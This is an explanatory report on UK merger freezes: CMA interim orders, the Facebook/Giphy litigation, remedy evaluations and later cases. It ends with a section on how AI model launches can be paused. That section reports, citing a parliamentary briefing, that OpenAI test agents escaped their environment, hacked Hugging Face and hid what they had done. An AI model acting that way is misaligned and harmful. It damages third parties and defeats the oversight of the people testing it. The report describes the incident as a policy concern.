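Anyone "aggrieved" by a CMA merger decision can apply to the CAT under section 120 of the Enterprise Act. The CAT must apply the same principles as a court hearing a judicial review, the procedure for checking whether a public body has acted lawfully. It can dismiss the application, or quash all or part of the decision and tell the CMA to decide again. Either side can then seek permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on a point of law.

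In a judicial review, the CAT can ask whether the CMA had the legal power to act, treated the company fairly, considered the right things, gave adequate reasons and made a rational decision, but not whether it made the best decision. Suppose the CMA refuses to let Alder, the dental software company, close its support centre in Leeds. Even if every member of the tribunal thought the closure harmless, Alder would lose on rationality unless it could show that no reasonable authority would have refused.

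### Stericycle and Intercontinental Exchange

The CAT set out much of this approach in 2006, before the CMA existed. Stericycle, a clinical waste company, had bought a rival called Sterile Technologies Group (STG) and put STG's managing director in charge of both businesses. The Competition Commission, which then ran in-depth merger inquiries, required a hold separate manager for STG. Stericycle objected that STG's operations and finance already had their own managers. It also argued that the monitoring trustee had seen no risk that the chief executive would weaken STG.

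In *Stericycle International LLC v Competition Commission* (2006), the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected Stericycle's challenge to the Commission's decision to appoint a manager. It held that the word "might" in the definition of pre-emptive action sets a fairly low threshold, so some risk is enough. The decision belonged to the Commission, not the trustee, and Stericycle had to show that it was unreasonable. The Commission did not have to explain why it had rejected each alternative.

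Stericycle also argued that the businesses were already too integrated for a manager to achieve anything. The judges thought the integration made an independent manager more necessary, since one person was now taking decisions for both companies. They gave little weight to a warning that staff might resign, because companies could otherwise use such warnings to hold the authority "to ransom".

Stericycle had also asked for temporary relief from the decision. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2006) put that request on hold when the Commission agreed not to enforce the decision until it had a trustee's report.

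Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which runs financial exchanges, did slightly better in 2017. It had bought Trayport, which supplies energy trading software, and the two companies had signed a new commercial agreement while an IEO was in force. The CMA decided that ICE must sell Trayport and end the agreement, and directed the companies not to carry out the agreement in the meantime. In *Intercontinental Exchange, Inc v Competition and Markets Authority*, the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the sale but quashed the requirement to end the agreement. The CMA can use its remedy powers only to deal with the loss of competition it has found, and it had not explained how ending the agreement would help the sale succeed, which the Tribunal called a serious failure.

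Even so, they left the direction in force. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2017) then recorded a deal under which the CMA would issue a new direction, keeping the agreement suspended while the CMA reconsidered. Although ICE had won the argument about reasons, the CMA decided again that July that the companies must end the agreement. The duty to give reasons is a check on a final remedy, but here the freeze outlasted the decision it was protecting.

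### What Facebook wanted released

Facebook sent the CMA its "carve-out requests" on 10 June 2020, the day after the order. It asked for its own business to be exempt from the duties on transferring ownership, reorganising, disposing of assets, and changing or retaining key staff. It asked for the duties on product ranges and on reporting to apply only where it supplied or procured GIFs. Giphy would stay under the full order, and Facebook would still have to obey the general bans on pre-emptive action and integration.

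Facebook complained that the order covered hundreds of businesses and more than 50,000 employees worldwide, even though Giphy provided only one input into parts of some of its services. The CMA said it could not decide until it knew how Giphy was connected, directly or indirectly, to the rest of Facebook. Facebook regarded this as an unreasonable demand for information on every entity, department and stream of work. It did not supply the information and applied to the CAT on 26 August.

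Facebook challenged only the CMA's handling of its carve-out requests, not the order itself or the CMA's use of a standard template. The CMA had declined to decide the requests without more information, but had not refused them. The CAT held that it could review that too, which is useful to companies because the CMA cannot avoid the courts by leaving a request undecided. But the main question was then whether the CMA could rationally ask for the information first, and asking for information is much easier to defend than a freeze on 50,000 people.

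Facebook's central argument went roughly like this:

1. The CMA may use an order only to prevent pre-emptive action, meaning action that could prejudice its investigation or obstruct a remedy.
2. The most extreme remedy it could impose was a sale of Giphy.
3. The carve-outs would preserve that remedy, because Giphy would remain separate and protected.
4. So the duties on the rest of Facebook served no lawful purpose, and the CMA's questions about the rest of Facebook were irrelevant.

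The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the courts had to find something wrong with the premises.

### The meaning of pre-emptive action

In 2020 the CAT rejected the narrow definition and held that pre-emptive action includes action that could affect the competitive structure of the market during the investigation, whether or not it would obstruct a remedy. The harm might fall on a rival, supplier or customer.

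Facebook made this its main ground of appeal. It argued that the CAT had given the CMA "a global power to freeze all markets everywhere in the world", simply because the CMA happened to be reviewing a merger. It supported this with three further points:

- A separate part of the Enterprise Act lets the CMA investigate whole markets. If the merger provisions reached as far as the CAT thought, they would duplicate or exceed those powers.
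- The CMA has a statutory duty to promote competition, and freezing a company's meaningful activities around the world does not promote it.
- EU law draws the line more narrowly. When KPMG Denmark was joining Ernst & Young, it gave notice to end its cooperation agreement with KPMG's international network before the merger had clearance. The EU's Court of Justice held that this did not breach the standstill, because ending the agreement did not contribute to the change of control, even if it affected the market.

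The CMA answered that its power covers action that would obstruct a final remedy. It said the power also covers action that the companies take because of the merger, or in connection with it, and that changes the market in a way the CMA may be unable to reverse at the end of its investigation.

In *Facebook v. CMA* (2021), the Court of Appeal agreed with the CMA. It relied on the wording of section 72, which lets the CMA prohibit things that it "considers" would be pre-emptive action and impose duties on how companies carry on their activities. The court thought Facebook had taken one sentence of the CAT's judgment out of context, and that the CAT had meant only action that the merging companies might take "in connection with or as a result of the merger". It also held that nothing required UK powers to match EU ones, and that the Ernst & Young ruling was not about controlling mergers after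 they had closed.

The judges did not separately answer the points about market investigations and the duty to promote competition. Their qualification does answer the complaint about a power over all markets, since an action unconnected with the merger falls outside the definition. But it gives a company little help while the order is in force. The duty on key staff, for example, covers changes that have nothing to do with the merger. A company that wants to rely on an action being unconnected with the merger must first persuade the CMA that it is.

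The EU's standstill is automatic, but as interpreted in Ernst & Young it forbids only steps that help to bring about the merger. The CMA must decide to impose a UK order, but the order can cover much more conduct, including what the acquirer does with products it already owned.

### Whether a sale of Giphy was the worst outcome

The Court of Appeal held that Facebook's second premise was wrong in law. Section 41 of the Act lets the CMA take any reasonable and practicable action to remedy the loss of competition and its adverse effects. The many measures listed in Schedule 8 include requiring an acquirer to supply goods or services. The judges gave the example of Facebook's own library of stickers, which are GIFs with transparent edges. If Facebook abandoned that library because it now owned Giphy, the CMA could in theory order it to reverse the decision.

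The example also shows the flaw in the third premise. An acquirer can weaken competition without touching the company it has bought, by closing the competing part of its own business. Suppose Alder keeps Birch in perfect condition but shuts down its own booking software. Even if the CMA then orders a sale of Birch, dentists will have one supplier where they used to have two, so an earlier order that protected only Birch would have kept the sale possible without preserving competition.

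The CAT accepted the CMA's specific reasons for looking beyond Giphy. Facebook's sticker library might have been an actual or potential rival to Giphy. Messenger and WhatsApp also took GIFs from Giphy's competitor Tenor. Oculus, Facebook's virtual reality business, might have been able to use Giphy's content. These facts and possibilities made the CMA's caution rational, though they did not prove that Facebook would do any harm.

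Facebook's prediction about the remedy was close. The CMA later decided that Facebook, by then called Meta, should sell Giphy. Hausfeld's *Key CAT judgment on merger control following Meta challenge* discusses Meta's challenge to that decision. But in June 2020 the CMA had not yet investigated the merger, so even a correct guess about the most likely remedy would not have justified giving up the other possible remedies.

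### Why the general ban was not enough

As a fallback, Facebook argued that it was irrational and disproportionate to apply the specific duties to its whole business. Even with the carve-outs, it would still have been subject to the general bans on pre-emptive action and on integrating Giphy. Facebook said those bans would already forbid any staff change or asset sale that threatened the investigation, so applying the specific duties to other changes was a burden with no benefit.

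The CAT accepted a CMA witness's evidence that the specific duties target the steps most likely to cause concern in the CMA's experience. In the CAT's view, the general bans did not give enough reassurance, particularly when Facebook's compliance statements left out the matters on which it wanted to be released from its duties. The Court of Appeal agreed, and added that the CMA was right to keep the specific duties in place until Facebook answered its reasonable questions.

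The judges could have said more about why the two kinds of duty differ. Facebook was right that they overlap in what they forbid, but under a general ban the company decides for itself whether a step is pre-emptive, and the CMA hears about it only if someone notices. A specific duty makes the company ask first, so the CMA decides. If only the general ban applied, Alder could decide in good faith that selling a product line had nothing to do with Birch, and the CMA might learn of the sale too late to stop it.

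### The questions Facebook did not answer

Facebook also argued that the CMA's requests for information were disproportionate and amounted to a refusal of the carve-outs. It wanted the courts to examine the requests more closely than a rationality test allows. Under the stricter forms of proportionality review, a court asks whether a public body could have achieved its aim with a lighter burden.

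The CAT applied a test from its 2012 ruling on the airport operator BAA. Under that test, when an expert authority makes economic judgements of this kind, the court asks only whether they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". This is essentially the same as asking whether they are rational, although the CAT said the rationality test is flexible and can take proportionality into account. The CMA also has wide latitude to decide what information it needs. The CAT found the requests rational and therefore not disproportionate. The Court of Appeal approved both the test and the result, and noted that Facebook had not seriously suggested the requests were irrational.

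So the courts never weighed the order's burden on Facebook against its benefit to the investigation. The CAT viewed Facebook's arguments about its size and the impracticality of compliance as complaints about the breadth of the template, which Facebook had not challenged.

Facebook's conduct also weakened its case. The CAT found a lack of "real and constructive engagement". Facebook had not even given the CMA a list of its subsidiaries, and had behaved as though it already had the carve-outs, which the CAT called a high-risk strategy. The CAT said Facebook should have answered what it could, even if it could not answer everything. Facebook did not appeal against these findings, so the Court of Appeal had to start from them. The court said that Facebook had made its requests and then "sat on its hands", and that the central problem was entirely of Facebook's own making.

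The CAT also dismissed Facebook's complaint that the order was too unclear to obey. It held that the wording was clear enough and that a company in doubt could ask the CMA. Facebook did not appeal on that point.

The CAT thought Facebook appeared to have "good grounds for submitting that the IEO is unnecessarily wide and burdensome". It said the CMA might agree once it had the information it had requested, and recognised that Facebook's first compliance statement had fallen due before anyone could settle the carve-outs. After the appeal, the CMA's chief executive, Andrea Coscelli, announced that both courts had endorsed its approach and its handling of the issue. Both did endorse its approach to requesting information, but neither held that the order needed to be as wide as it was.

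### Could a company that answered every question have won?

The courts deferred to the CMA for two reasons. The first is that it is an expert body making economic judgements, which remains true throughout a case. The second is that it knows very little about the companies when it makes an order. Most of the reasoning in *Facebook v. CMA* depends on this second reason, which the judges used to explain the low threshold, the broad template and the practice of freezing first and granting derogations later.

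A lack of information is a good reason for the CMA to impose a wide freeze, but a much weaker reason to keep it once the company has supplied what the CMA asked for. By that logic, the CMA should have less latitude as the company provides more information. Neither court had to decide this, because Facebook had not answered the CMA's questions.

The CMA's latitude depends partly on what it does not know, and the courts also leave it wide discretion to decide what it needs to know. This is awkwardly circular, because the CMA could in principle keep the whole freeze in place by continuing to ask questions. Companies have some protection, because the CMA's requests for information need a reasonable foundation, the Act requires it to consider requests to vary an order as soon as reasonably practicable, and the CAT can review a failure to decide. But no court has yet said how many rounds of questions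 are too many.

If Facebook had answered all the CMA's questions in the summer of 2020 and the CMA had still refused the carve-outs, Facebook would probably have won on subsidiaries with no connection to GIFs, because it is hard to think of a rational basis for keeping them frozen. It would probably have lost on the sticker library, Messenger and WhatsApp, where the CMA had concrete concerns. The carve-outs as Facebook first drafted them would probably have failed too, because they went further than even the broad release of June 2021.

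A company that cooperates is more likely to get derogations from the CMA than from a judge. The CMA granted Facebook its first release less than six weeks after the CAT's judgment.

A future company could also challenge the template itself, which Facebook did not do. That challenge seems likely to fail, because the Court of Appeal remarked that section 72 is "undoubtedly broad enough" to cover the template's terms. A large company might have a better chance of challenging a CMA decision to keep the full template in force after the company has shown which of its businesses are unrelated to the merger.

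The time a challenge takes is another obstacle. The CAT took just over 11 weeks to decide Facebook's case, longer than the whole of phase 1. A company that wins will usually get a new decision from the CMA instead of a derogation, and the CMA may reach the same result with better reasons, as it did with ICE.

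## What freezes cost and whether they protect remedies

The courts asked only whether the CMA had acted rationally, so they never had to decide whether the benefits of freezing mergers justify the burdens. The evidence on that question comes from the CMA's counts of its orders, its studies of past remedies, and a few cases that show what was left of the target when the CMA ordered a sale.

### How many orders the CMA makes

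The CMA made 212 IEOs in the eleven years to March 2026, 185 of them for completed mergers. *UK merger control*, by Sorcha O'Carroll (2026), the CMA's senior director for mergers, gives the yearly figures. The last column of the table adds the average preparatory period before phase 1 to the average length of phase 1.

| Year to March | Orders in completed mergers | Orders in anticipated mergers | Derogations | Working days before and during phase 1 |
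|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20 | 1 | 47 | 68 |
| 2017 | 26 | 6 | 78 | 68 |
| 2018 | 18 | 2 | 51 | 62 |
| 2019 | 24 | 5 | 73 | 69 |
| 2020 | 16 | 3 | 70 | 74 |
| 2021 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 92 |
| 2022 | 13 | 4 | 168 | 97 |
| 2023 | 32 | 4 | 94 | 109 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 36 | 103 |
| 2025 | 6 | 1 | 47 | 107 |
| 2026 | 12 | 0 | 40 | 86 |

These numbers are small. In the last of these years the CMA's mergers intelligence staff looked at 902 transactions, so the CMA made about one order for every 75 deals. Orders can also come in clusters. The CMA's *Merger Update* (2026) records two orders on 6 February 2026 and a third on 10 February against Welltower, an American property company that had bought several groups of care homes.

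The CMA granted 748 derogations over the eleven years, or about three and a half per order. Since it granted about 40 amendments and consents in the Giphy case alone, most orders must have needed very few.

O'Carroll gives no average duration for the orders, but the length of the reviews is a rough guide. On the latest averages, an order that began with the preparatory period and ended with phase 1 would last 86 working days, or about four months. A phase 2 inquiry would add 6.3 months before the final report, and the order would then continue until the acquirer had carried out any remedy. In individual cases, the CMA released LDC and Gressingham Foods after about three months, while the freeze on Giphy lasted three years.

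### What a freeze costs

The counts do not include what companies spend on complying. The acquirer pays its own lawyers, the monitoring trustee and any hold-separate manager, and has to wait for any savings it expected from combining the businesses. The CMA also has to employ a specialist team to handle derogations, trustees and breaches.

Much of this expense falls on mergers that turn out to be harmless. According to O'Carroll, the CMA called in 115 mergers through its intelligence work between April 2017 and March 2025 and found a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in 37. Some of the 115 had not closed and may never have been under an order, so these figures are only a proxy, but they suggest that about two in three companies the CMA freezes on its own initiative have done nothing that needs a remedy.

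Whether that is too many depends on what the remedies are worth. Suppose that combining Alder and Birch, the two dental software companies, would save them £600,000 a year. A four-month freeze then costs them £200,000 in delayed savings, before legal fees. If only one freeze in three protects a remedy that customers need, each of those remedies must be worth at least £600,000 to customers to cover the cost of all three freezes, or £60 for each of the 10,000 dental practices in the market. The figure would have to be higher if some of the remedies would have worked without a freeze.

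A freeze can also harm the business it protects. The UK's 2022 note to the OECD acknowledges that a target may spend the whole investigation under hold-separate measures, possibly with temporary leaders, and that this can affect staff morale. Employees who do not know who will own their company next year have a good reason to look for another job, even if the acquirer obeys the order.

### What the CMA learned from old remedies

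The CMA and its predecessors have reviewed past merger cases since 2004 to find out whether the remedies worked. The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2019) covers 18 cases. Staff read the files and interviewed those involved, such as the merging companies, buyers, competitors and trustees. They asked why the authority had chosen each remedy, how it was put into practice and whether it had worked as the authority expected.

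The aluminium company Alanod's purchase of its rival Ano-Coil shows what can happen without a freeze. By the time the authorities came to choose a remedy, around 1999, Alanod had integrated Ano-Coil so thoroughly that there was no viable separate business to sell. Ordinary integration was enough to cause this, even without bad faith. The Competition Commission fell back on seven rules for Alanod's conduct, which the OECD note describes as having had limited effect.

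The CMA contrasts this with the publisher Emap's purchase of ABI Building Data in 2004, where hold-separate measures preserved a business that Emap then sold successfully. It draws similar lessons from three other cases in which the authorities quickly halted integration and, where necessary, reversed it. They appointed an outside hold separate manager in all three, and the CMA considers those managers critical to keeping the businesses viable. When the bus company Stagecoach bought a competitor in Preston, the target still had staff who knew the bus industry, so the manager came from another industry and supplied financial and strategic judgement.

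In one of the three cases, the merger of the food companies Deans and Clifford Kent, the CMA learned that a hold separate manager may want to buy the business. The CMA sees no need to forbid this, but the trustee then has to watch the manager more closely, since a manager who plans to bid could gain from making the business look weak.

The CMA updated its findings in 2023 and added five cases. The lessons on freezes are nearly identical to those of 2019, so the update adds little on this point. There are several reasons to be cautious about both reports:

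- The CMA chose the cases for their variety and deliberately included many unusual remedies. It says itself that the sample is too small and too mixed for reliable statistics.
- The CMA's predecessors handled 15 of the 23 cases, according to the CMA's *Understanding past merger remedies* (2023). All five of the cases above date from before 2014, when the CMA gained its present power to impose a freeze at phase 1.
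- The CMA was mostly marking its own work. It hired two outside firms for the five new cases, but one of them, NOCON, sells monitoring trustee services, and the suggestions that came out of the exercise included greater use of monitoring trustees. The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2023) is open about what NOCON does.

Even so, the main conclusion is believable because it hardly depends on statistics. An authority cannot order the sale of a business that no longer exists, as Alanod clearly illustrates. The evaluations are much weaker evidence about how broad a freeze has to be. None of the lessons compares a broad order with a narrow one, so they cannot show whether the order had to cover Facebook's 50,000 employees to keep Giphy saleable.

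A freeze also cannot make a badly chosen remedy work. When the dairy company Müller bought part of its rival Dairy Crest in 2015, the CMA accepted Müller's promise to process milk for a smaller supplier, Medina, so that Medina could compete for supermarket contracts. Müller also had to keep Medina's commercial information from its own staff, and the monitoring trustee told the CMA that Müller took this duty seriously. Medina still went into liquidation in November 2022. The CMA concluded that the remedy had relied too heavily on an inexperienced company keeping its costs down in an industry with very thin margins.

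The OECD note describes a more recent success, involving the ticket reseller viagogo's purchase of StubHub. The deal closed in February 2020, shortly before the pandemic shut down live events. With no tickets to resell, viagogo might have been tempted to let StubHub decline. The CMA had imposed a freeze just before the deal closed, and it used a trustee to check that StubHub was getting enough money to keep competing. It also granted more than 30 derogations from the freeze. In 2021 it ordered viagogo to sell StubHub's business outside North America, and it approved a buyer about six months later.

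### What was left of Giphy

On 30 November 2021 the CMA ordered Facebook, by then called Meta, to sell all of Giphy. The CMA found that Meta could weaken other social networks by restricting their access to GIFs or demanding more user data in return. It also found that Giphy had been developing an advertising business that might have challenged Facebook's, and that Facebook had shut that business down at the time of the merger.

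Meta challenged the decision. In June 2022 the CAT rejected most of its arguments but held that the CMA had wrongly withheld some information from Meta, so the CMA reconsidered the case and reached the same conclusion that October. In May 2023 Meta agreed to sell Giphy to Shutterstock, a supplier of stock photographs, for $53 million, and the sale closed in June. Press reports had put Meta's 2020 purchase price at $400 million, of which $315 million was cash. Giphy sold for 13% of that reported price, or 17% of the cash portion.

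Much of the visible damage to Giphy came before the three-year freeze, which restricted what Facebook could do with the company. By the time the CMA made its order, Facebook had disbanded Giphy's sales team and ended the activities that brought in revenue. The OECD note says the early integration left Giphy "in a significantly weaker position" than before the merger.

Several other things could have lowered the price:

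- Giphy was worth more to Facebook than to most buyers. If part of the original price was for control over something that rival networks used, Shutterstock had no reason to pay for it.
- Meta had to sell, and only to a buyer the CMA approved. Other bidders would have known this.
- Interest rates were much higher in 2023, which made investors less willing to pay for companies with little revenue.

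The freeze probably also contributed to the fall. Three years is a long time for a small technology company to face an uncertain future, and replacing staff was harder when some changes needed the CMA's consent. Separating these effects properly would require comparing Giphy with a similar company that was not under a freeze. But the freeze seems to explain a fairly small part of the fall, because Giphy had already lost its advertising business before the freeze began.

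The sale price mostly measures Meta's loss, which the freeze was not meant to prevent. The freeze achieved its minimum aim, because Giphy got an independent owner and its library and connections to other apps survived. But it did not bring back Giphy's advertising business. The CMA could have ordered Facebook to start rebuilding that business in 2020, as it had ordered Tobii to restart Smartbox's projects the year before. Instead, it made no unwinding order during the investigation and told Meta to restore some of Giphy's activities as part of the sale, when they had already been gone for 18 months.

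### Aramark and Entier

All four CMA phase 2 inquiries that ended in the year to March 2026 concerned mergers that had already completed. In three of them, the CMA required the acquirer to sell all or part of the target. One was Aramark's purchase of Entier, which supplies catering to offshore installations in UK waters.

In January 2026, ten months after imposing its freeze, the CMA found that the merger harmed competition and decided that Aramark must sell Entier's UK business. Akin Gump's *Q2 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, reports that Aramark had earlier offered to give up only some of the overlapping contracts, along with the staff who worked directly on them. Aramark later withdrew the offer, did not make another, and declined a meeting with the CMA about remedies.

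The freeze kept a better option available. Aramark's offer resembled what the CMA calls a carve-out, in which the buyer gets selected contracts and assets instead of a working business. The CMA found in 2023 that carve-outs are riskier. Customers may refuse to move their contracts, buyers struggle to check what they are getting, and the seller can use negotiations over what is included to keep its new competitor weak. If Aramark had spent 2025 merging Entier's kitchens, managers and purchasing into its own, a carve-out might have been the best remedy the CMA could get. Because Entier was still a separate company, the CMA could order the sale of the whole UK business.

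The health of that business is harder to judge, because the CMA had no monitoring trustee until November 2025 and so had little independent evidence on whether Entier was losing staff or customers. The freeze has also outlasted the review. Aramark tried to challenge the decision but filed its papers just under a day late, and the CAT refused to extend the deadline. Akin Gump thought this had effectively settled the matter, but O'Carroll still listed the case as under appeal on 23 April. In May, 14 months after making the order, the CMA was still granting derogations under it.

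### BT, TalkTalk and a freeze on a failing business

Unlike Entier, which was a going concern when Aramark bought it, TalkTalk was in administration when BT bought its consumer and wholesale businesses on 5 October 2026. Administration is the UK procedure in which an insolvency practitioner takes over a company that cannot pay its debts. The businesses had 2.5 million customers and revenue of about £1.2 billion a year, but they were losing money. *Nandy intervenes in BT's TalkTalk deal, citing risk to life* (Young, 2026) reports that several potential buyers had failed to agree on a sale of the whole business.

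The same day, Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, issued a public interest intervention notice under section 42 of the Enterprise Act. Such a notice lets a minister weigh other public interests against competition. Nandy was concerned about public health, critical national infrastructure and supply to vulnerable customers, because hospitals, ambulance services and medical alarms depended on TalkTalk's networks. She gave the CMA until 19 October to report on competition.

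BT said the two companies would keep competing during the review, according to Mobile News. The CMA did not rely on that assurance, and on 7 October it ordered BT not to combine the businesses. It is unclear whether the order was an ordinary IEO or was made under the Act's separate rules for public interest cases. Under the seven-day rule for ministerial interventions, an ordinary IEO would have lapsed on 11 October, eight days before the CMA's report was due, unless Nandy adopted it. It is also unclear whether the CMA granted BT any derogations, for instance to let it send its own managers into TalkTalk.

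By 20 October, less than two weeks after the CMA's order, the government had let the rescue go ahead. Lutz Schüler, the chief executive of BT's rival Virgin Media O2, had wanted a full investigation. In Telecompaper's *VMO2 CEO calls for in-depth investigation of BT, TalkTalk deal*, he objected that the CMA had two weeks to do work that usually takes months, and warned that the credibility of the UK's competition rules was at risk. The review was unusually short. The CMA had about ten working days, while even its straightforward phase 1 clearances under its new targets took an average of 24, not counting the preparatory period.

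A normal review would have been expensive, though. BT expected TalkTalk to lose about £60 million in the rest of its financial year, or roughly £10 million a month. If the CMA had frozen the businesses for ten months while it completed both phases, BT might have had to cover about £100 million of losses without being able to reduce them by combining the companies. BT might not have bought TalkTalk on those terms. Telecompaper's *UK govt issues Public Interest Intervention Notice for BT, TalkTalk deal* reports that BT welcomed the minister's notice because it would speed up the review.

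On the other hand, BT already owned TalkTalk by the time the CMA made its order, and customers' phones were working. A freeze normally requires the acquirer to keep the target running, so it could have protected those customers through a longer review. Whether a longer review would have been worthwhile depends on whether anyone else would have bought TalkTalk, because otherwise there was no competitor to save. The CMA had reasoned this way in a 2025/26 case, when it cleared the takeover of Aston Barclay, a struggling car auction company. It found that Aston Barclay would probably have left the market anyway, and that the likely buyers of its sites would not have become strong competitors.

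There is at least some reason for doubt about TalkTalk. The failed talks were about the whole business, so someone might have bought part of it. Mike Fries, chief executive of Liberty Global, which co-owns Virgin Media O2, later revealed that his company had been interested, according to TelcoTitans' *All Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) articles*. But he had his own reasons for raising the subject. The CMA had just provisionally found that a $2.7 billion fibre deal involving Virgin Media O2's owners could harm competition (Law360, *CMA Worries Nexfibre's $2.7B Deal Could Hinder Competition*), and the owners cited the TalkTalk decision when asking it to reconsider.

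The case also shows a limit of any freeze. The CMA's order kept BT and TalkTalk separate so that a different outcome remained possible, but once Nandy had intervened, the decision was hers and not the CMA's. She could allow the merger even if the CMA had competition concerns, and keeping the businesses separate would then have served no further purpose.

### Faster reviews and an unchanged power

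The TalkTalk decision came after nearly two years of government pressure on the CMA to do more for economic growth. The government replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 and gave the agency a new policy "steer" in May. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* (2026) describes the result as a less interventionist approach to global mergers.

The CMA has not obviously become less willing to freeze completed mergers since the steer. The number of orders fell from 36 to 8 in the year to March 2024, well before the steer. It rose from 7 to 12 in the first year after the steer, even though the CMA's phase 1 decisions fell from 41 to 32. These numbers are so small that one busy acquirer could account for the rise.

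Shorter reviews have probably made freezes shorter. In June 2025 the CMA began aiming to finish the preparatory period within 40 working days. The period averaged 39 working days in the cases covered by that target, compared with 71 across all cases the year before. A company under an order from the beginning would therefore spend about six weeks less under it. Phase 2 has not become faster.

In December 2025 the CMA said it would be more willing to accept behavioural remedies, which are promises about how a company will act, and this change could matter more in the long run. A promise to supply rivals at a fair price does not need a separate target as a sale does. If the CMA relies on such promises more often, keeping the target separate becomes less important, though the CMA's own evaluations found that behavioural remedies worked only in narrow circumstances.

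In January 2026 the government consulted on changes to the law. None of the main merger proposals, and nothing in the outline of the Competition Reform Bill that followed in May, would alter section 72. Some of the proposals would still affect freezes indirectly:

- Closed lists of criteria for deciding which mergers the CMA can investigate might put a few deals beyond its reach, and therefore beyond the reach of an order.
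- The CMA would have 20 working days instead of 10 to consider remedies at phase 1. That could prolong some freezes by two weeks, but it could spare other companies a phase 2 inquiry and many more months under an order.
- Ministers would have to approve a wider range of the CMA's guidance.

The CMA supports most of the package but objects to the proposal on guidance, which it fears could make it slower to adapt and less independent. The proposal matters for freezes because the Act contains little on how the CMA should use its power to impose them. The test for derogations, the single working day for comments and the presumption in favour of the standard template all come from guidance. If the proposal covered that guidance, a minister could press for looser orders without asking Parliament to change section 72.

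## How an AI model launch can be paused today

No UK regulator has a general power to make a developer hold back an AI model because the model might be dangerous. The CMA can freeze a merger with little more evidence than a press release, but an AI launch stops only if the developer chooses to stop, a foreign government intervenes, or a UK regulator has another legal ground to act, such as a breach of data protection law.

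### Four kinds of release

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so how easily a developer can stop a release depends mainly on who has a copy.

| Kind of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can do to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and software | Switch it off |
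| Limited access | Outsiders the developer has chosen, such as security teams | Close their accounts |
| Hosted release | Anyone who signs up, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls | Switch it off, or block some users or countries |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Remove the download, but not the copies people already have |

Developers often move through the first three in order, but they are not required to, and some publish the weights straight away. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

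Internal use can also harm outsiders. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They also took steps to hide what they had done. A rule that applied only from public release would not have covered that test.

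### How Anthropic staged its own launch

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered a leap forward in hacking ability. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure how much the model helped in finding them.

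On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic announced a related model, Mythos 5, at the same time. A member of the House of Lords later described Fable as "Mythos with guardrails".

The organisations in Project Glasswing therefore had about two months to repair their software before the public could use a comparable model. That is roughly what a regulator would want from a pause, and Anthropic arranged it without an order. But Anthropic decided who got early access, when the wait should end and which safeguards were good enough, and it had a commercial interest in each decision. A competitor with a similar model could have released it without waiting.

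### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

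Anthropic presumably had no quick way to find out each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to check it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic certainly had no time to build such controls. A peer told the House of Lords on 16 June that the company had had less than 90 minutes to act.

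Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. But in a statement that appears in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The US government used export controls because they were the law available to it.

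The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the ban on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear from this wording what test Anthropic had to pass.

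This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a newly launched model. It shows that a developer can switch off a hosted model worldwide within hours, and that a pause of under three weeks can be long enough to change the model's safeguards. It also shows how imprecise a power can be when it is used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. British users lost access because of a decision in which no British authority had a say. In July, after the delay, the chair of the Commons business committee asked ministers how the UK could reduce its dependence on the United States (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)).

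California may create a legal power to halt AI models. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

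### What the AI Security Institute can do

The UK already has a public body that tests models before launch, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. AISI reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it their recent leading models before release, eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

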